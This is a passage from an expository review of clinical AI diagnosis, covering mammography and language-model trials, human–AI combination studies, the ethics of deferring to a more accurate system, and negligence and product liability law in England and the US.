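The researchers tested AI-supported reading for non-inferiority, allowing up to a 20% rise in the rate of interval cancers. AI-supported reading passed, since the observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The 12% difference could easily be chance, and a European expert panel correctly calls it non-significant in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) nevertheless presents it as an achievement of the trial.

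The evidence for higher sensitivity is better, but most of the gain comes from the 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 women found at screening, and only a small part from the 0.2 fewer interval cancers. If interval cancers are counted as the misses, the AI group's sensitivity is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. It would still have risen to about 78% if the rate of interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000.

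Some of those extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and treating them sooner may help. Others might never have harmed the woman, so finding them would be overdiagnosis. The European panel infers a real benefit because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. But harmless cancers can also be small, so this evidence isn't conclusive. Sánchez points out that none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Later screening rounds could provide better evidence, because if the software found cancers early, fewer should appear in the AI group in the next round.

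MASAI shows that a screening programme can reduce radiologists' reading by 44% without a large increase in interval cancers. An outside radiologist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain notes that the trial tested one AI system with one type of mammography machine in one country, and that its radiologists had moderate to high experience. A programme with less experienced readers could get a different result, because only one radiologist reads most of the mammograms.

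### Language models in randomised trials

AI has also improved detection in colonoscopy. In a trial of 685 patients cited by Sánchez, doctors with AI support found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 54.8% of patients, and doctors without it found them in 40.4%. In both colonoscopy and mammography, the software marks something a doctor can look at again. Diagnosing a patient from a history and test results is more open-ended, and trials of AI for that task have been less encouraging.

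A 2024 trial gave physicians written cases to diagnose, with or without access to GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model. According to Sánchez, physicians scored 76% with access and 74% without, while the model alone scored 92%. Access to a much more accurate system barely improved the physicians' scores. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* notes that other early trials reached different conclusions. That 2026 study randomised 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, to diagnose complex written cases with or without AI help.

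*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with real patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma in medicine, provide much of the primary care there. The researchers randomly chose 52 of 103 officers to receive a tool based on GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. It read the notes as the officer typed them and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, a missed diagnosis or death.

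Of the 9,347 patients in the main analysis, treatment failed for 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment could reverse the direction of the raw result because the two groups' patients were spread very unevenly across the clinics. Neither the raw nor the adjusted result shows a clear effect.

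Officers who had the tool wrote better notes. In a review of 2,000 visits, their odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher than those of officers without it. This suggests better diagnosis, but officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so the reviewers may partly have been grading the model's text.

The tool may still be useful. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. They estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as hospital admissions and deaths. The tool may also have had less effect because the officers often didn't follow its advice fully. In 1,000 cases with a red signal, experts rated about 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but the officers followed it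 fully in only about a fifth of the cases.

### Whether the two together beat either alone

In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development and their partners tested a way to combine physicians' and AI diagnoses without any clinician having to decide whether to accept the machine's advice. They used 2,133 written cases from an online platform for doctors, along with 40,762 diagnoses submitted by physicians. They gave the same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses.

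A computer program then combined the lists. It first used a standard medical vocabulary to match different names for the same disease. Each diagnosis earned a score of 1 if first on a list, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The program multiplied each score by a weight based on how accurate its source had been on other cases, then added up the results.

Suppose two doctors have a weight of 1 each and a model has a weight of 1.2. The first doctor lists muscle strain and then pneumothorax, the second lists pneumothorax and then pericarditis (an inflammation around the heart), and the model lists pulmonary embolism and then pneumothorax. Pneumothorax scores 0.5 + 1 + 0.6 = 2.1, and pulmonary embolism is second with 1.2. Pneumothorax ranks first, although only one of the three put it first, because their wrong answers were all different.

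Zöller and colleagues found that adding a single physician improved the results of every model, even though most of the models were more accurate than the average physician. An individual physician named the correct diagnosis in 30% to 38% of the cases where a model left it off its list, and a model named it in 31% to 51% of the cases where a physician missed it. The models agreed with one another more than with physicians, especially when they were wrong, so a second model was less likely than a physician to correct the first model's mistakes.

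The study also reports that all five models together outperformed 85% of the physicians. That figure is less reliable than it sounds, because many physicians had diagnosed only one or a few cases, which is little evidence of their ability. Physicians could also enter only one diagnosis, while the models always gave five, which favours the models whenever a correct answer anywhere on the list counts. The platform selected cases partly for their teaching value, and the researchers excluded those with images. They say the improvement is probably an upper limit on what clinics could expect.

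A wider review was much less favourable to combining people and AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from medicine and many other fields, and measured the differences between groups in standard deviations (Hedges' g). People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

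The second comparison is slightly harsh. Luck helps determine which of two measured results is higher, so the higher one tends to be a slight overestimate. That can't easily explain the most striking pattern, though. The combination beat both people and the AI alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

### When a combination helps

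The two studies are consistent because they differed in who or what chose between the answers. In the Max Planck study, a program chose, using weights it had learned from other cases. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. A combination can outperform both members only if their errors differ and the person or program deciding can usually tell which one to follow.

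Suppose a system and a clinician diagnose the same 100 patients.

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 65 | 10 |
| Clinician wrong | 15 | 10 |

The system is right for 80 patients and the clinician for 75. Exactly one of them is right for 25 patients, so a clinician who always knew when to follow the system would diagnose 90 correctly. One who tossed a coin in those 25 cases would average 77.5, which is worse than the system alone. To beat the system, the clinician has to choose correctly in more than 15 of the 25 cases, or 60%. If the system and the clinician always made the same mistakes, choosing between them could not improve accuracy.

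Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They cite experiments that used the same design for different tasks. When classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. The explanation for this difference is plausible, but neither the experiments nor the review tested it directly.

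People may also learn when to trust their own judgment or the AI's if they find out which was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the studies in the review and found that most gave participants little opportunity to learn. Combinations of humans and AI tended to do better in experiments that told participants the correct answers. Explanations from the AI were linked to better results when participants also received this feedback, and to worse results when they didn't. These findings are tentative because the experiments differed in other ways too. A hospital could still cheaply show radiologists the confirmed diagnoses in cases where they and the software disagreed.

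Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest giving each side the part of the task it does better. Only three of their experiments did so, and the average gain was not statistically significant. MASAI worked somewhat like this, because the software decided how many radiologists would read a mammogram and the radiologists decided whether to recall the woman.

### How long a finding lasts

Hall (2026) reports in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* that the MASAI trial tested version 1.7 of Transpara. The last women joined the trial in December 2022, so two years of follow-up for interval cancers ended in December 2024. Version 2.1 became available to clinics that same month, over a year before the main result appeared in January 2026.

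Larsen and colleagues ran both versions on the same Norwegian mammograms. The top score of 10 marks a mammogram as high-risk, and in MASAI two readers examined each high-risk mammogram.

| Measure | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, including interval cancers | 0.908 | 0.928 |
| Cancers found at screening that scored 10 | 642 of 737 (87.1%) | 689 of 737 (93.5%) |
| Interval cancers that scored 10 | 90 of 200 (45.0%) | 89 of 200 (44.5%) |
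| Radiologists' false alarms that scored 10 | 774 of 3,071 (25.2%) | 963 of 3,071 (31.4%) |

The new version is better overall, but its improvement in high scores is limited to cancers that radiologists had already found without it. Among interval cancers, the outcome that mattered most in MASAI, 23 moved into the top category and 24 moved out, so the total barely changed. The new version also gave the top score to more of the women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily. MASAI's result probably still holds approximately for version 2.1, but nobody can calculate from old mammograms how radiologists would respond to the new scores.

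Language models have changed faster. On 70 published cases, Brodeur and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave an exact or very close diagnosis in 72.9% and o1-preview, an early version of o1, in 88.6%. Agweyu and colleagues therefore call their Kenyan result a "temporal benchmark" and expect newer models to reason better. But a better model might not have changed the result of the 2024 trial, because GPT-4 alone already scored 92% and the physicians had difficulty using its answers.

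An update can reverse a finding that the clinician and the system are more accurate together than the system is alone. In the example of 100 patients, suppose the clinician chooses correctly in 70% of the 25 cases where exactly one of them is right. Together they diagnose 82.5 patients correctly on average, compared with 80 for the system alone. The manufacturer then releases a version that is right for 90 patients. The clinician is still right for 75, but now both are right for 70, only the system is right for 20, and only the clinician is right for five. If the clinician still chooses correctly in 70% of the cases where exactly one is right, the pair diagnoses 70 + 17.5 = 87.5 patients correctly on average, which is more than before the update but fewer than the system's 90.

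A hospital can keep an accuracy comparison fairly current by storing a set of cases with confirmed diagnoses and the answers clinicians gave without seeing any AI output. It can then run each new version of the system on those cases without asking the clinicians to repeat their work. It should replace the cases regularly, as with any reused test set. It should also collect new answers from clinicians, since years of working with a system may change how well they diagnose without it. Repeating a randomised trial for every version is impractical, but a new trial may be justified when an update changes many outputs or gives the software a different role in decisions.

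## Whether a clinician should defer to a more accurate system

Suppose a hospital has tested its pneumothorax classifier on its own patients and found that the current version is right more often than its radiologists. The classifier then flags an X-ray on which a radiologist sees only a skin fold. She has to sign a report before anyone knows the true diagnosis. The test result is a reason to trust the software, but it isn't enough to determine how much weight she should give her own reading.

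### The argument for deference

The case for following the software rests on three premises:

- When only one of the two is right, it is usually the system.
- The clinician can't reliably pick out the exceptions.
- Wrong diagnoses harm patients, and she should do whatever causes the least harm.

Together these imply that she should follow the system every time. In the earlier example, the system was right for 80 of 100 patients and the clinician for 75, so a clinician who always overrode the system would misdiagnose five more patients in every 100 than one who always followed it. Some of those errors could be fatal.

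In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London argues that where medicine's causal knowledge is incomplete, explaining how a result came about can matter less than producing it and verifying its accuracy. He discusses which systems medicine should accept, not what to do in a single dispute, but if he is right, a doctor shouldn't override an output only because she can't explain it.

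The argument for deference is weakest in its claim that clinicians can't tell when the system is wrong. Suppose the clinician overrides the system for only eight of the 100 patients, when she feels most certain, and she is right about six of them and the system about two. Then 84 patients get the correct diagnosis, compared with 80 under full deference. If she is right about two and the system about six, only 76 do. The system's accuracy is the same in both cases, so a hospital that wants to know whether overriding leads to more deaths has to follow up the overridden cases. The general evidence favours deference, since Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with an AI more accurate than they were did worse on average than the AI alone. But an average over many tasks is weak evidence about an experienced radiologist who rarely overrides.

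A clinician who wants to minimize harm can also be justified in acting against an output that is probably right. Suppose the software finds no pneumothorax on an X-ray, and the radiologist, having taken that into account, still puts the chance of one at 20%. If catching a pneumothorax does 20 times as much good as an unnecessary CT scan does harm, a scan is worthwhile whenever the chance exceeds about 5%. She should therefore order the scan, even though by her own estimate there is an 80% chance that the software is right.

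### Averages and individual patients

One objection to deference is that a system's higher average accuracy doesn't show that it is more accurate in a particular case, since the doctor may be better than average. Berz argues that a claimant who calls the doctor negligent for not deferring would have to show that the system's superiority was decisive for that particular case, patient and doctor, which is rarely possible.

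Berz compares this with the courts' reluctance to let population statistics prove what happened to one person. In *XYZ v Schering*, the court considered whether studies linking oral contraceptives to cardiovascular injury could establish that the pill had caused particular women's injuries. One proposed test was whether the pill had at least doubled the risk, because above that point it would have caused most of the injuries among users.

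The comparison is limited, because a court decides afterwards who should pay and can dismiss a claim for lack of proof, while a doctor has to act now. Everything she might rely on also comes from other patients, including her own experience, which is drawn from a smaller group that nobody counted carefully. The objection is more useful as a demand for narrower figures. If the X-ray shows a patient lying down, for example, the radiologist needs to know how often the software and radiologists like her are right about such patients.

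### Evidence that the system lacks

The clinician may also have information the software lacks. Suppose the classifier gives an X-ray a well-calibrated 5% chance of pneumothorax, but the radiologist knows that the patient was stabbed in the chest an hour ago. Suppose too that, among patients with similar X-rays, a stab wound is eight times as common in those with a pneumothorax as in those without. Starting from the software's 5% rather than ignoring it, she raises the odds from 1:19 to 8:19, which is a probability of about 30%.

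A defender of deference can reply that doctors had this kind of information all along. If the hospital found the system more accurate than radiologists who had their usual access to notes and colleagues, then knowing more than the software does not by itself justify overriding it. The clinician needs evidence that is unusually strong in this case, such as a stab wound. She also has to avoid counting that evidence twice, because if the software had read the emergency notes, its 5% would already account for the stabbing.

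The reply fails when the comparison took the doctors' usual information away, as it did when Brodeur and colleagues gave physicians only written records.

### Reasons that someone can answer for

On this view, a doctor who tells a patient whether she has cancer owes her a reason that she can question, and "the software gave a high score" isn't one. Berz appeals to law and trust, arguing that the clinician must be able to justify the decision in terms others can understand, however sophisticated the system.

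The best reply is that the software's track record is itself a reason the clinician can give. A radiologist could say, "In patients like you this software misses one case in 20, and I miss one in eight." Doctors already justify decisions this way when they rely on a laboratory test whose chemistry they couldn't describe. But the track record is the same for everyone with the same score, so it gives the patient nothing specific to her own case that she could challenge. It wouldn't reveal, for instance, that the software had processed the wrong image.

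The demand for reasons therefore supports checking that the system was suitable for this patient and recording why the doctor followed or rejected its diagnosis, but not replacing a more accurate answer with a less accurate one that is easier to explain. A doctor who relies on the system's diagnosis still has to discuss treatment with the patient, since two people with the same disease may want different treatments.

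### Gains overall and harm to a few

Like an update, deference can reduce total errors while increasing them for one group. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 patients.

| Who decides | Errors in group A (900) | Errors in group B (100) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 108 (12%) | 15 (15%) | 123 |
| System | 72 (8%) | 20 (20%) | 92 |
| System for A, clinicians for B | 72 | 15 | 87 |

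If everyone defers, 31 fewer patients get a wrong diagnosis, but group B has five more errors. Berz argues that judging only by the total would sacrifice the few for the many, and that the few are likely to be racial minorities, people with rare conditions and others underrepresented in the training data.

When the hospital can identify group B in advance, nobody has to make that sacrifice, because deferring only for group A produces the fewest errors. When it can't, the choice is hard, because refusing to defer prevents five errors in group B but adds 36 in group A. Someone who counts every patient equally will accept that group B does worse. Berz rejects this reasoning and wants a standard of care that respects each patient's rights. However, neither side can assume that human judgement is fair to group B. In the table, clinicians also do worse with group B than with group A, and a hospital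 that tests only the software by subgroup would miss this.

Patients may be entitled to know about such differences. Under *Montgomery*, an English-law standard for informed consent, doctors must disclose risks that a reasonable patient would consider significant. Berz thinks this may cover a known weakness of the system in the patient's own group, but perhaps not the fact that it was never tested in that group. That could give hospitals a reason not to test, but Berz adds that relying on a system untested in that group could itself be negligent, which weakens the incentive.

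### Peer, expert or instrument

Philosophers have long debated what a person should do when an epistemic peer, someone equally well informed and equally capable, reaches a different conclusion. The conciliatory view holds that each should move toward the other's conclusion, since neither has independent reason to think the other is mistaken. The steadfast view holds that a person who assessed the evidence correctly may keep her conclusion. Two radiologists can often avoid the problem by discussing the image. For example, one might point out lung markings beyond the suspicious line, which suggest a skin fold, and the other might change his mind.

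A clinician can't have such a conversation with a classifier that outputs only a score. In *On the ethics of algorithmic decision-making in healthcare* (2020), Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens accept that machine learning may make diagnosis more accurate, but its opacity makes it hard to assess how reliable a particular diagnosis is. They argue that this uncertainty may undermine clinicians' epistemic authority. The radiologist can't see the software's reasoning, so she can neither find a flaw in it nor adopt it as her own.

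In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (2022), Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel would let AI provide many of the second opinions that doctors now seek from colleagues. If the AI disagrees with the physician in charge, they would have another human help resolve the disagreement. This keeps much of the efficiency of AI while leaving people responsible for disputed decisions.

How the clinician should respond depends on what she takes the system to be. If it is a peer, she should give its conclusion about as much weight as her own. If it is an expert, she should defer, as a patient usually defers to a surgeon without following every argument. If it is an instrument, she should treat its output as a measurement with a known error rate. "Instrument" seems the best description of a classifier, because it directs her to evidence she can obtain. An instrument's output can still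 deserve considerable weight. A doctor who thinks a patient's potassium is normal will usually change her mind when a reliable blood test shows otherwise.

Error rates also show how much a disagreement should shake confidence in both sides. Suppose the question is whether a disease is present, the system is right 90% of the time, the clinician 80%, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the system is right is

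(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.69.

When the two disagree, the system is still more likely to be right than the clinician, but it is wrong in nearly a third of these cases, three times as often as usual. If independent evidence favours the clinician's answer by more than 2.25 to 1, she is more likely to be right.

Language models complicate the classification because they can answer objections. The reasons they give may not be what produced the diagnosis, but a clinician can still check many of them. If the model cites a low oxygen reading that she overlooked, the reading is evidence whether or not the model used it to reach the diagnosis. But a model that withdraws its diagnosis merely because she objects gives her no new evidence.

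### What patients and clinicians prefer

Surveys have mostly found strong support for the doctor. Lennartz, Dratsch and colleagues (2021) surveyed 229 patients waiting for CT or MRI scans in Cologne between February and May 2020 for *Use and Control of Artificial Intelligence in Patients Across the Medical Workflow*. If a physician and an AI disagreed about a diagnosis, 66.8% said they would follow the physician and 2.6% the AI. Another 24.5% were undecided, and the rest didn't answer. The paper's summary reports 96.2% for the physician because it leaves out everyone who didn't choose a side.

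The patients rated AI above physicians at planning treatment according to the latest science, so they weren't hostile to it in general. On a scale from 1 to 5, their acceptance of AI for diagnosis averaged 3.9 with a physician's supervision and 1.6 without. Acceptance was also lower for more serious diseases, which matters because many diagnostic products are for dangerous conditions.

Medical students held similar views. *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine* (McLennan, Meyer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed first-year students in Munich in October 2019. Of the 833 who answered, 82.5% agreed that the physician's judgement should prevail over that of a "well-tested and accurate" algorithm, and 8.4% agreed that the algorithm's should prevail. Students could agree with more than one statement, and 30.5% thought the patient should choose. The question concerned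 treatment, and the students had only just started their course, so their answers reflect beliefs formed before clinical experience.

Both surveys predate ChatGPT, and attitudes may have changed since. Newer evidence from practising radiologists suggests that distrust of AI persists when it disagrees with the clinician. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, published in June 2026, surveyed 65 radiologists about software that detects bleeding inside the skull. About half (50.8%) trusted the software when it agreed with them, but only two (3.1%) trusted it when it contradicted their first impression.

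If radiologists act on that attitude, the software can rarely correct them. But they may have had good reason for it, since only 18.5% thought false alarms were infrequent enough to be acceptable, and when a condition is rare, most of the flags they dispute may be false alarms. The survey measured only opinions, so it can't show who was right.

Patients' preferences affect what a hospital should tell them, though they can't show whether the physician or the software is more accurate. A patient who expects a physician to make the final decision could reasonably complain if the physician had a policy of always following the software. Patients might also answer differently if they knew the physician's and the software's error rates, which the Cologne question didn't include.

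### Negligence in English law

A patient who sues for negligence has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, fell below the required standard and thereby caused her harm. For doctors, the standard comes mainly from two cases, both of which the defendants won. In *Bolam* (1957), a patient suffered severe injuries during electroconvulsive therapy because staff had neither given him relaxant drugs nor restrained him. Medical practice on these precautions varied at the time, and the court held that a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what he did. In *Bolitho* (1997), which concerned the failure to intubate a child who died, the court added that this opinion must have a logical and defensible basis.

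If the radiologist dismisses a flag that proves correct, the mistake alone doesn't make her negligent. If only a third of flags are right and she examined the image carefully, other radiologists would probably support her. But if 95% are right and a CT scan was available within minutes, their support might not be enough under *Bolitho*, which requires experts to have weighed the risks against the benefits.

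The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published its Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms on 7 July 2026, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement covers non-deliberate harms under English private law, as the Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* explains. It is guidance and doesn't bind the courts. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that the statement concludes existing law can resolve most disputes without AI-specific legislation.

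Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) applies the Taskforce's statement to medicine. The *Bolam* test remains central, and reasonable care depends on the profession, the task and the situation. A doctor who doesn't understand a tool well enough, or doesn't oversee its output, risks a finding of negligence. The AI can't be liable because it has no legal personality.

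A doctor can also be negligent for not using AI. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* describes the taskforce's example of a radiologist who fails to use a system that is extremely effective at finding tumours and available at a reasonable cost. The example does not extend to a duty to defer, because a radiologist who considers the system's output and disagrees with it has still used the system.

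Suing the hospital may be simpler than suing the doctor. Clyde & Co reports that an NHS trust keeps a non-delegable duty of care, which means it can't pass responsibility to a supplier and is unlikely to escape liability by blaming a defective tool. The trust may then be able to recover money from the developer under their contract or the law on contribution between wrongdoers.

The patient still has to prove causation. If she complains that nobody ran the software, she must show what would probably have happened if somebody had, which may be impossible once the manufacturer has replaced the version available at the time.

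Many people in healthcare remain dissatisfied with the law. A national commission set up by the UK's medicines regulator received 761 responses to a call for evidence. In each group, between 77% and 88% of respondents considered the liability framework insufficient or found significant gaps in it, according to Mondaq. The Royal College of Radiologists has called for a national deliberation on liability where AI was involved. The responses came before the taskforce's final statement that courts can decide these cases under existing principles, but radiologists still can't tell from that statement how a court would decide their own cases.

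### When a doctor might have to follow the system

Berz proposes more specific conditions. A duty to follow an output could arise only if

- a regulator has approved the system, and the doctor is using it within its intended scope;
- a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) or a medical royal college has endorsed its use; and
- the doctor can understand in clinical terms why it produced this output.

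Even then, the doctor could depart from the system's output with a good explanation, such as the patient having a condition the system wasn't designed for, but unease alone wouldn't be enough. If a system became generally accepted without formal endorsement, professional custom could substitute for it. Berz concludes that doctors have no general duty to follow AI under present law.

Following an endorsed system would ordinarily count as reasonable, but not always. Berz gives the example of software that fails to flag a brain tumour and a doctor who then orders no more tests. The doctor might be negligent if the symptoms pointed to a tumour, the patient fell outside the system's scope, or the system's own explanation contradicted its result.

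The advantage of the endorsement condition is that an expert body can evaluate training data, which a busy doctor can't, and can also consider patient subgroups. Its weakness is that endorsement takes time and the software keeps changing. A recommendation based on trials of one version gives a doctor less reason to follow the next version, so an endorsement should state which versions it covers.

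The interpretability condition is harder to defend. Berz suggests meeting it with heat maps, LIME and SHAP, but such explanations can misrepresent what the model computed, and experiments have not shown that they protect clinicians from its errors. The condition could accept a system with a persuasive but misleading heat map, yet would exclude one that had reduced deaths in a randomised trial but offered no explanation. Berz is right that doctors need a way to recognise when an output doesn't fit the patient. Information about where the system fails, or a warning that the patient differs from those in the training data, might help more with this. Berz lists such a warning among the features of a good interface.

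The taskforce's radiologist example seems to require less than Berz does, at least for a duty to use AI. Browne Jacobson describes the example as requiring a very effective and affordable system, and doesn't mention endorsement or explanations. Both positions are predictions until courts decide cases on the question.

### What a court may infer from missing records

In the earlier example, a woman asked in October why the software had cleared her X-ray in February. If the hospital has deleted its logs, she may be unable to prove what went wrong. English courts sometimes hold such a gap against the party that created it. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co*, an employer had not taken compulsory noise measurements, so the court judged the worker's evidence more favourably and the employer's more sceptically.

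Courts do not always draw an inference from missing records. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan*, a call log was missing, but nobody had a duty to preserve it, and the court refused to draw the inference the claimant wanted. Berz concludes that a court is most likely to draw an inference from missing AI records if the hospital had a duty to keep them and that duty existed to protect people in the patient's position. A legal duty to log outputs would therefore make the patient's case much stronger, although the burden of proof would formally stay with her.

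Patients could also try *res ipsa loquitur*, the principle that some accidents do not normally happen without negligence, as when a surgeon leaves a swab inside a patient. Berz thinks this will rarely work for AI, because even a well-tested system makes errors and control is usually divided among the developer, the hospital and the doctor.

The same rules give doctors a reason to document disagreements. Clyde & Co advises clinicians to record why they used a chatbot, what they asked it, how they applied its answer to the patient and why they agreed with it. If the radiologist disagreed with the system, a note explaining why she thought she saw a skin fold would be just as valuable.

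### How jurors judge doctors who disagree with AI

In the United States, a jury usually decides whether a doctor met the standard of care, after hearing experts from both sides. Legal scholars warned that because the law favours standard care, doctors would take a risk by following AI advice that departed from it. Researchers have since tested this prediction on members of the public.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, recruited about 2,000 American adults in March 2020. Each read about a woman with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor had either followed the advice or given the other dose. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How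 Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added German participants. The table groups the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

| Participants | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
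| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | about 6.1 | 5.31 |

In the 2020 experiment, agreement with the AI raised the doctor's rating by 1.22 points whichever dose the doctor gave, while giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68. A doctor who rejected unusual advice and gave standard care was therefore rated no more favorably than one who followed the advice. The scholars' warning seems to have been wrong, at least for people judging a short written case.

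The pattern recurred in Tacconelli and colleagues' American results, which they present as a successful replication, but the benefit of the AI's agreement fell to 0.42 points, about a third of its former size. The two experiments recruited through different survey companies, so the drop may not reflect a real change in attitudes. Still, the legal advantage of agreeing with AI now looks smaller than the first experiment suggested.

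The German physicians' views matter because German courts appoint medical experts, whose opinions often decide the case. The physicians rated the doctor's decisions more favourably overall than either group of laypeople did, and they judged it equally reasonable to follow the AI for both doses. But the 248 physicians came from four academic hospitals, and few may have had the experience of a court-appointed expert.

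Experiments in radiology are closer to the problem of a disputed diagnosis. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study of more than 1,300 people, which suggested that people consider a radiologist more culpable for missing an abnormality if an AI found it. Giving participants the AI's error rates reduced this effect, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* A radiologist's lawyer would therefore want the jury to know how many of the AI's flags are false.

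How a radiologist reviews a scan also affects the verdict. In a follow-up study, nearly 75% of mock jurors thought a radiologist who had reviewed the scan once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% when the radiologist had reviewed it twice. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* also reports the 53% figure. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a second review would help when the AI has also missed the abnormality.

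Grayson Baird, who worked on both studies, warns that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because a mistaken disagreement can be used against them. A radiologist who accepts every flag to protect herself will order many unnecessary scans, and the harm from those scans is less likely to lead to a lawsuit than one missed cancer. So legal pressure to defer isn't evidence that deferring is better for patients.

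These experiments all have the same basic limits. Participants in the chemotherapy studies heard no opposing experts and didn't discuss the case with other jurors. Their scenario also concerned treatment rather than diagnosis. Most real malpractice claims settle before a jury hears them, though the expected verdict influences the settlement.

### Claims against the manufacturer

A patient whose doctor reasonably relied on a wrong output may have no case against the doctor and may sue the manufacturer instead. In the United States, product liability claims allege a manufacturing defect, a defective design or a failure to warn. Sreekumar and Horton explain in *Liability and Preemption in the New Regulatory Framework of Data Driven Healthcare* that federal law can block, or "preempt", such claims. A 1976 statute bars states from imposing safety requirements on medical devices that differ from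 the FDA's, and the courts treat a successful lawsuit as a kind of state requirement.

The manufacturer's protection from lawsuits depends on how the FDA reviewed the device. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court applied the bar on state-law claims to devices with premarket approval, the strictest form of review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it gave less protection to devices cleared through the 510(k) route, because that review establishes similarity to an earlier device, not safety. Most AI devices are cleared through 510(k), so their manufacturers are generally easier to sue. But some courts have blocked claims about 510(k) devices where the FDA had set specific requirements for that type of product.

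Even a protected manufacturer can be sued for breaking the FDA's rules if state law already recognises that kind of claim. Sreekumar and Horton mention changes that the FDA never reviewed. A patient harmed by an update outside the manufacturer's change control plan might therefore have a better claim than one harmed by an update within it. For an authorised change, a court would probably have to decide whether the FDA had actually examined the feature that failed, which could depend on how detailed the plan was.

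In England, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 lets people claim for defective products without proving negligence, but it may not cover software on its own. Clyde & Co suggests that the Act might apply to a scanner with built-in AI but not to a chatbot that a doctor consults. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms, is reviewing the Act's definition of a product and expects to consult the public later in 2026.

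A developer could also face a negligence claim. According to Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026), the taskforce suggests that a company whose software interprets scans may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, harmful and hard for radiologists to detect. The company's own test results would therefore be important evidence. If they showed that the software missed small pneumothoraces that radiologists also tend to miss, the company could hardly argue that it had expected radiologists to catch them.

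Some patients will still have no successful claim against anyone. The doctor may have relied on the software reasonably, the hospital may have tested it properly, and the manufacturer may have met every requirement, yet the output was wrong. Where patients systematically can't establish who was responsible, Berz suggests considering no-fault compensation, which would pay them without proof of negligence, or dividing liability among the parties in proportion to their responsibility. Berz expects either change would probably need legislation.

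## Handling a disagreement over one patient

Few disagreements between a clinician and a diagnostic system reach a court. Someone has to settle them on the day, before anyone knows the true diagnosis. A hospital can leave the decision to whoever is on duty or choose a rule in advance. The rule affects how many cases staff miss and how many healthy patients have needless tests.

### What clinicians do now

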